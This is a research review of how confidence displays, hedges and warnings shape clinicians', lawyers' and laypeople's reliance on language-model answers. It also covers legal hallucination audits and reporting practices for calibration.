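A warning about a doubtful dose or diagnosis prevents harm only if the reader acts on it. Researchers test whether readers do by showing them a model's answers, some of them wrong, and varying the warnings and other signals shown with them. They measure trust, which is how reliable readers believe the system to be; appropriate reliance, which is accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones; and final accuracy, which is how often the readers' own decisions are right.

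### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half the doctors got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

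Reviewers scored each doctor's diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing which group the doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

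If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors lost about 28 points on those cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats the gap between the groups as a measure of automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output. Neither group saw confidence percentages, hedges or warnings matched to the errors, so the 14-point gap shows how much harm confident errors can do, but not how much a warning would prevent. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

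Explanations may not be enough to protect doctors from biased AI predictions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### A traffic light beside each recommendation

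*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial that did test a confidence signal. Two groups, totaling 72 doctors trained in AI, assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the recommendations for both groups contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, then a percentage and a traffic light showing confidence in each recommendation. According to the trial registration, which Syfrah reproduces, red meant low confidence.

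The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be very small or about as large as the loss in the first trial. This result is the most direct evidence here that a confidence signal can improve doctors' decisions. But the doctors received the general accuracy figure and the traffic lights together, so the trial can't show which helped. The overall score also doesn't show whether doctors rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or both.

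The benefit may be smaller for errors a model makes on its own. The percentages came from averaging the ratings of three other language models, which could probably recognize many of the planted errors. But language models may share real misconceptions, in which case all three could approve the same wrong diagnosis, much as all eight sampled answers sometimes agreed on a wrong one in Wang and colleagues' tests.

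### What readers infer from an explanation

Most chatbots don't display a traffic light, so readers have to judge an answer by its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran a series of experiments in which 301 people in the United States each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

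The models' internal confidence, taken from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The standard explanations gave readers little of the information about likely errors that the token probabilities contained.

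In a second set of experiments, the models' answers were worded to show low, medium or high confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure". They came with a long explanation, a short one or none, and GPT-3.5's replies were typically 115, 34 and 9 words long, respectively. Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident, and also when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations didn't help them spot errors, since their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to matter. A hedge at the start of a long reply may therefore produce less caution than the same hedge in a short one.

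To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match. In those ratings, readers' confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. The doctors in the traffic-light trial had medical training, which may explain why a confidence signal improved their decisions.

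### First-person hedges

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight yes/no medical questions and let them use any source, including web searches. One group answered without AI. The others also saw a fictional search assistant's replies, which the researchers had adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. Half of the replies were wrong.

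Some participants saw no hedges. Others saw a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" on half of the replies, or an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates of agreement and accuracy, and are approximate because those rates are statistical estimates, not simple averages.

| Group | Gave the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong |
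|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 95% | 67% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 98% | 52% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 96% | 60% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 83% | 34% |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points. The improvement came from people rejecting more of the wrong replies. They accepted right replies at least as often as before, perhaps because they could confirm them with a search. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance.

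However, the trial tested hedging, not calibration, because the researchers placed the hedges at random. A hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than any other. In the first-person group, accuracy was 76% on hedged replies and 74% on unhedged ones, compared with 64% among people who saw no hedges. The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general, which was useful when half of the replies were wrong.

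People's beliefs about the system's trustworthiness hardly changed, but first-person hedges reduced their willingness to use it, another measure of trust, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A company might therefore be reluctant to adopt these hedges even though they improved accuracy.

### When withholding an answer would help

None of the trials described here tested abstention directly, but the group without AI gives some idea of its effect. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its unhedged reply answered correctly 33% of the time, compared with 66% for people without AI. When it was right, the figures were 95% and 83%. Withholding a wrong reply would therefore gain about 33 percentage points of accuracy on that question, and withholding a right one would lose about 12. Withholding is the better choice when the probability p that the reply is right satisfies

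33 × (1 − p) > 12 × p, or p < 73%

This threshold assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that people behave as they did in the trial.

Of the questions that the AI answered wrongly, people using a search engine without AI also got about a third wrong. Tang and Chen cite a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues for a similar point about medical systems, that deferral "relocates error rather than removing it". An operator should count the errors of the people who take over as well as those of the model.

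### Phrases, percentages and formats

Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on a trivia answer after different opening phrases:

| Phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

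All of these figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be due to chance, but the gap between "pretty sure" and "sure" is probably real. A developer who wants a phrase to convey 80% confidence would have to test how readers interpret it.

Percentages are more precise than phrases, but Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misinterpret them. None of these trials compared a percentage with a phrase expressing the same confidence. Microsoft's design guidance gives examples of both and advises developers to test them with their own users, because measures against overreliance can backfire.

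*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists performed best when the model explained its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Longer text may therefore help specialists who can check the reasoning, although it misled the readers Steyvers and colleagues studied. Conformal prediction also produces lists, which could have the same effect even if 90% of them contain the right diagnosis.

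### Why trust is a poor measure of safety

Some studies of confidence displays report higher trust as a success. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine doctors reviewed an AI system's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When they could also see where the system was uncertain, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither figure measures how many errors they caught, and a faster review could mean they caught fewer.

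The rate at which clinicians override a system has the same weakness. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that a framework with confidence scores reduced overrides from 88% to 33%, and to 1.7% for predictions with 90% to 99% confidence. If 5% of those high-confidence predictions were wrong, a 1.7% override rate would mean that clinicians had accepted at least 66% of the errors.

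People can also rely more on advice they trust less. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat remotely. Clinicians agreed with the AI more often than with a familiar scoring rule, though they reported trusting it less. Because the AI was always right, the experiment couldn't show whether they would have rejected wrong advice.

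A better study counts both kinds of mistake, as *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* did with dermatologists. They switched to the right answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they were wrong and the AI was right. They kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where they were right and the AI was wrong. The advice therefore corrected 139 errors and caused 82, a net gain of 57 right answers.

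These dermatologists relied on the AI too little, unlike Qazi and colleagues' doctors, who relied on it too much. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found a tendency to distrust and override algorithms, which is strongest among highly trained experts. The dermatologists had also formed their own opinion first, and people may be reluctant to abandon a diagnosis they have just made. Calibration might help such readers more by identifying advice they should follow than by adding warnings. The high-confidence answers would need to contain very few errors, because they would persuade doctors to give up diagnoses that are sometimes right.

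### Do readers stop noticing warnings?

One objection to hedging is that people will learn to ignore it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that a model that hedges on every response gives no useful signal. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a tool that advised clinicians during routine work in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. A minority of its recommendations were poor, and clinicians lost confidence in it and ignored many of the useful ones. The study concerned advice in general, not confidence warnings, but unnecessary warnings could plausibly have the same effect.

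Kim and colleagues' participants paid attention to hedges, even though half of the replies had one. In the first-person group, people said they had used the AI's answer for 57% of hedged replies and 73% of unhedged ones, and they searched the internet more often after a hedge. However, participants answered only eight questions in about 20 minutes, and a doctor who sees hedges every day for a year might react differently.

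Selective warnings should hold readers' attention better because a larger share of them are justified. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. If every answer carries a disclaimer, only 5% of the disclaimers are justified. If the model warns only about its 100 least confident answers, and these include 40 of the errors, 40% of the warnings are justified. With a weaker confidence signal, those 100 warnings would cover fewer errors, and readers would have less reason to pay attention to them.

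The other 10 errors would carry no warning, and readers might trust them more because of that. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." In the group with impersonal hedges, people agreed with 85% of the unhedged replies, compared with 81% in the group that never saw a hedge. That difference is small and may be due to chance, but the risk is worth testing properly.

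A trial could settle much of this by assigning readers at random to one of four displays:

- no warnings
- the same disclaimer on every answer
- warnings on the answers with the lowest calibrated confidence
- the same number of warnings, placed at random

Comparing calibrated warnings with random ones would show how much calibration contributes beyond any general caution the warnings cause. Comparing them with the disclaimer would test whether selective warnings work better than blanket ones. The trial should last for weeks and use the model's own errors at their usual rate.

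Such a trial would also have to be large. Suppose a warning reduced the share of wrong answers that people accept from 67% to 52%, as first-person hedges did. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 165 wrong answers in each group. If 5% of the model's answers were wrong, each group would have to read about 3,300 answers, and more if the same people read many of them. Planting errors in half of the cases greatly reduces the number of answers needed, but it also makes general suspicion work unusually well.

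The participants in these trials were clinicians or members of the public. None tested whether a warning would stop a lawyer from filing an invented citation, which a lawyer can usually check by looking up the case.

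## Legal audits and records of errors in use

Language models sometimes cite cases that don't exist, or real cases that don't support the argument they are cited for. A lawyer can check in a minute whether a case exists, but checking whether it supports an argument takes longer because someone has to read it. Researchers have tested how often models make both kinds of mistake, and court records show that some of these mistakes reach judges.

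### Questions built from court databases

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 on questions about American federal court cases. Newer models have since replaced all four. The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each level of the courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They based the questions on facts already listed in databases, such as who wrote each opinion and whether the court upheld the earlier ruling, so that software could mark the answers.

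Across all questions whose answers were in the databases, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time, GPT-3.5 69%, PaLM 2 72% and Llama 2 88%. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024) gives a range of 69% to 88% because it describes an earlier version of the study, which did not include GPT-4.

The averages combine very different questions. The table shows GPT-4's error rates when the prompt included three worked examples.

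| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided this case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is the case's citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Name a case that the opinion cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | Not asked |

The prompt gave the case's citation, and the format of a Supreme Court citation reveals the court, so the 0% error rate is not very impressive. On the last question, random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

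Across all questions and models, errors were more common for cases from lower courts and fell sharply for the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases. This fits Kalai and Vempala's theory that models make up facts that appear rarely in their training text, since far more web pages discuss famous cases than obscure district court rulings. Dahl and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The citation question seems to show the opposite pattern, with the fewest errors for district courts, because Dahl and colleagues counted abstentions as non-errors. GPT-4 declined to give a citation for 18% of the Supreme Court cases, 53% of the appeals cases and 73% of the district court cases. When it answered, it was wrong 84%, 99% and more than 99% of the time, respectively. Per 1,000 questions, it gave about 136 correct citations for the Supreme Court, 5 for the courts of appeals and 1 for the district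 courts. Abstaining was the right policy for district court cases, but a lawyer would have learned almost nothing about them from GPT-4.

How often GPT-4 abstained also depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked for a word-for-word quotation from a district court opinion, it declined 99.9% of the time. When they added three examples of real quotations, it declined only 26% of the time and invented a quotation the other 74%. It gave almost no genuine quotations with either prompt. The examples may have suggested that every question had an answer the model was expected to give.

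Questions with a false premise caused many errors too. The researchers asked what a judge had argued in a dissent that the judge never wrote. GPT-4 described the imaginary dissent in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases. Llama 2 almost never did, but often only because its output wrongly stated that a real case or judge did not exist.

### How well agreement predicted accuracy

Dahl and colleagues estimated each model's confidence by sampling ten more answers to each question and counting how many agreed with the model's main answer. All four models were overconfident by this measure. The researchers then rescaled the confidence estimates with a form of Platt scaling.

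| Model | Error rate | ECE before rescaling | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58% | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| PaLM 2 | 72% | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| Llama 2 | 88% | 0.421 | 0.035 |

GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but its confidence was less reliable than that of GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 until the researchers corrected it. Llama 2 ended up with one of the lowest calibration errors, but only because rescaling pushed all its confidence scores below 30%. A system that gave only answers with at least 50% confidence would withhold all of Llama 2's wrong answers, but also the roughly one answer in eight that was right.

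The study measured a model's confidence by the agreement among its sampled answers, not by their tone, and PaLM 2's agreement matched its accuracy fairly closely. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a review for lawyers, incorrectly reports that the study found no correlation between a model's expressed confidence and its accuracy.

Databases don't record the answers to some of the most important questions, such as a case's central holding (the legal principle it established). For these, Dahl and colleagues asked each model the same question twice and used GPT-4 to detect contradictions, since two contradictory answers can't both be right. GPT-4 contradicted itself about the central holding of 60% of Supreme Court cases and 83% of appeals cases, in samples of 100 each. The true error rates are probably higher, because a model that repeats the same mistake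 passes this test.

### Commercial tools that search legal databases

Several companies sell legal research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. LexisNexis advertised its tool as giving "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims with 202 questions: 80 on general legal research, 70 on the law of a particular place or time, 30 on simple facts and 22 with a false premise. They registered the questions in advance and graded the answers by hand. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but the tests date from March to May 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a newer version of its tool.

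They called an answer accurate if it was correct and cited valid sources, and incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims. They called it a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
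|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 18% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of questions, but for different reasons. Ask Practical Law AI searches only a collection of articles by its publisher's own lawyers, so it often failed to give a complete answer. When it did give one, it was wrong almost half the time. A law firm that compared only the hallucination rates per question would think the two tools were equally safe.

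GPT-4, without access to a legal database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. The researchers told it, "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", to make its answers comparable with the legal tools' answers. The result therefore doesn't show how often GPT-4 would have warned users about its errors without that instruction.

Answer length may explain part of the gap in hallucination rates between Westlaw's tool and Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a single false statement made a whole answer count as a hallucination. If Lexis+ AI's errors were spread evenly through its text, answers as long as Westlaw's would contain at least one error about 26% of the time. That is still below Westlaw's 33%, but with only 202 questions, each rate could be off by five to seven points by chance.

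### Real cases cited for the wrong point

Many of the errors involved real cases. Magesh and colleagues call a correct answer "misgrounded" if the source it cites is misinterpreted or doesn't apply. Their example is the true statement that the American constitution protects same-sex marriage, followed by a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A lawyer who relied on that citation in court would have no support for the argument.

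More dangerous errors cited a real case but misstated what the court had said. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money. The court had held the opposite. Another answer from the tool stated that a court had recognized players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, when the court had only described an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant.

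A confidence score for the citation would probably miss such errors because it doesn't measure whether the case supports the sentence before it. The tool copies the case's name and number from a document it has just retrieved, so their token probabilities are likely to be high. If the tool retrieves the same document each time, repeated samples will tend to cite the same case. Looking the case up in a database would confirm only that it exists.

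A useful confidence score would reflect both whether the cited case exists and whether it supports the claim. Suppose a system is 99% sure that a case exists and, if it does, 60% sure that it supports the claim. Its confidence that the citation is sound should then be 0.99 × 0.60, or about 59%. If the system showed only the 99%, a lawyer would have little reason to read the case.

Magesh and colleagues also found that Westlaw's tool stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. Westlaw marks such cases with a red flag. The researchers believe that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any flagged case. If they are right, the tool kept the claim even though the flag was strong evidence that it was out of date. Withholding the claim or showing the flag beside it would have been safer.

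A second model may not be a reliable checker either. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a page of a real legal authority supported a claim. When the authority discussed the right topic but made a different point, frontier models accepted the citation 40% to 63% of the time. These are the hardest cases for a checker, so these rates don't apply to citations in general.

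### Types of legal error

Researchers now divide legal errors into finer categories, partly because some are much harder to catch than others. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) distinguishes invented sources from real sources that a model misdescribes or misapplies. If an answer cites Article 1300 of a civil code with 1,260 articles, anyone can spot the error by opening the code. But someone has to read Article 1062 to discover that it covers a married couple's joint property, not their joint debts as an answer claimed. A model can also treat a local regulation as overriding a national statute, or cite the right article but the wrong paragraph.

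*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) based its categories on errors that courts had described, including citations to pages that don't contain the claimed passage and quotations that don't appear in the case. Software can find a misquotation by searching the text of the decision, so a firm can catch these errors without measuring the model's confidence. Calibration matters more for errors that a text search can't find, such as a subtle misreading of what a court decided.

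Automated checks can also distort error rates. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the hallucination rate a study reports depends on how complete its reference database is. If a model gives 1,000 citations, 50 of them invented, and the database contains only 90% of real cases, the check will flag the 50 invented citations and about 95 real ones. The study will then report a rate of about 14.5% instead of 5%. Calibrating the model on these labels would make it underconfident about obscure but real cases.

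*Typed Hallucination Auditing and Calibrated Multi-Agent Debate for Trustworthy Legal AI* (June 2026) measured errors by type in a different task, extracting clauses from 510 commercial contracts. Lawyers had already marked which of 41 kinds of clause each contract contained. Four models searched each contract for all 41 kinds, in three separate runs.

Models got the content wrong in about 52% of the clauses they correctly found. This overall hallucination rate excludes clauses that a model missed or invented, which the audit counts separately. Within each model, the error rate was roughly 38 to 40 percentage points higher for amounts of money and obligations than for dates. A single confidence correction for all clauses would therefore leave a model too confident about amounts and obligations and not confident enough about dates.

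The audit also measured whether models tended to add conditions to a contract or omit them. The score is the share of a model's errors that add a condition minus the share that omit one, so a model with 20% and 10% scores +0.10. Two models with the same 52% error rate had scores with opposite signs. A model that omits conditions may be more dangerous for a company that must meet its obligations. But the score reflects only a minority of the errors, because 62% to 71% concerned a clause's scope and didn't count toward it.

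### Later tests of legal tools

A test by the evaluation company Vals AI in July 2025 found a smaller gap between legal tools and general chatbots. According to LLRX, the legal tools were 78% to 81% accurate, ChatGPT with web search was 80% accurate, and lawyers were 69% accurate. LLRX concludes that about one in five of the tools' answers contained errors. That may be too pessimistic, because incomplete answers can also count as less than fully accurate. In the test by Magesh and colleagues, 35% of Lexis+ AI's answers weren't accurate, but only 17% were hallucinations.

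LLRX also describes a randomized trial by Schwarcz and colleagues that measured errors in the finished work of 127 law students. Students who used a tool with retrieval had about as many hallucinations as students without AI. Those who used o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval, wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations. The trial is closer to legal practice than a test of the tools alone, because the students had a chance to catch the errors. However, it compared tools rather than ways of showing confidence.

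Changes in the law cause errors that calibration on old questions can't prevent. In one exam, OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, a rule about when judges should defer to government agencies. The Supreme Court had overruled the doctrine in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. Before that ruling, high confidence in *Chevron* would have been justified, and a correction fitted to earlier exam questions would not have lowered it. The system needs an up-to-date database to avoid this error.

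### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023, a New York judge found "bogus judicial decisions" in a brief that a lawyer had produced largely with ChatGPT. In February 2026, LLRX reported nearly 1,000 documented cases in which lawyers or people representing themselves had submitted AI hallucinations to courts. LLRX does not explain how the cases were collected or counted, so readers can't tell which countries are included or whether several false citations in one lawsuit count as one case.

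These cases show that confident errors get past users and into court, but not how often, because nobody knows how many filings people have written with AI. The number may be very large. Stanford HAI cites research by Daniel Ho that found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in two California counties, excluding debt collection. A sign of AI use isn't evidence of an error, and software that detects such signs can be wrong.

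The number of errors that nobody noticed is also unknown. Suppose people had filed a million documents written with AI and courts had found invented citations in 1,000 of them. The visible rate would be 0.1%, but if courts had noticed only one in 20 of the affected documents, the true rate would be 2%. The number of recorded errors could also grow because more people use AI or more judges check citations, even if the models have improved.

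Invented cases are probably overrepresented in these records, because an opponent who can't find a case will tell the judge. A misleading description of a real case is easier to overlook, and anyone who notices it may take it for ordinary bad lawyering.

Working out what calibration would have prevented is even harder. A court's decision may quote the false citation, but it won't normally record the model's confidence in it. An investigator would need the original prompt and the same version of the model to estimate whether a calibrated system would have flagged the answer. Even if it had, the lawyer might have ignored the warning. In the trial by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges still accepted about half of the wrong medical replies. For wholly invented cases, software that looks up each citation before the lawyer sees it may be a better remedy than calibration.

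Medical case reports have similar limits. A report about a patient injured after following a chatbot's advice can show that such harm happens, but not how many people followed similar advice safely or were harmed without seeing a doctor. The doctor may also have only the patient's account of the conversation, which could leave out a warning the chatbot gave.

A hospital or law firm could learn much more from its own records. It could record the system's confidence in every answer, including those it withheld, and have experts grade a random sample. If 20 of 1,000 sampled answers were wrong and 15 of those had confidence below a proposed threshold, the threshold would have stopped three-quarters of the errors. The same sample would show how many correct answers the threshold would have withheld. Staff would still have to follow up with some users to find out whether the errors caused harm.

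### Three denominators for a hallucination rate

Public comparisons of language models can also mislead, because "hallucination rate" has no single denominator. A developer can divide the number of wrong answers by all the questions, by the questions the model answered, or by the questions it didn't get right. The choice makes a large difference for the two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared on SimpleQA:

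| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 77% | 21% |
| Questions the model answered | 79% | 57% |
| Questions the model didn't get right | 97% | 25% |

The share of all questions that the model answered wrongly measures how often users would receive errors if they asked similar questions. The share of its answers that were wrong is the selective risk, which matters to someone who has just received an answer. The share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

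More than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong, yet it looks quite safe by the last measure, at 25%. Conversely, a model that answers every question and gets 95% right has an error rate of only 5% but scores 100% by the last measure, because it never abstains. A hospital choosing between models should therefore ask for the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, from which it can calculate all three rates.

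These counts still don't show how confident a model was in its wrong answers.

### What developers publish about calibration

Developers rarely publish figures on how well their models' confidence matches their accuracy. A review by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine public model reports, including those on DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3, although all nine gave results on dozens of tests of ability and safety. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did describe how training with human feedback had affected the model's calibration, but reports on later models didn't include this information.

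The oldest of the nine reports is Llama 3's, from 2024, and several are from 2026. They can't show what developers measure privately, since a company might test calibration without publishing the results.

Measuring calibration takes too little extra work to justify leaving it out. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, the standard measures need only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. Developers already mark most test answers, so they would mainly need to record the confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every leaderboard add a calibration column and that peer reviewers treat missing calibration results as a flaw in the method. They accept that calibration is harder to measure for long answers, because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as the confidence or correctness of a whole reply.

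A calibration column would help, but a single ECE figure could be falsely reassuring, as it was for Llama 2 after rescaling. A more useful report would show, at confidence thresholds such as 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99, how many questions the model answered, how many it got wrong and how many correct answers the threshold withheld. It would also report medicine and law separately, and include the prompt and the method of measuring confidence so that a hospital or law firm could repeat the test on its own questions.
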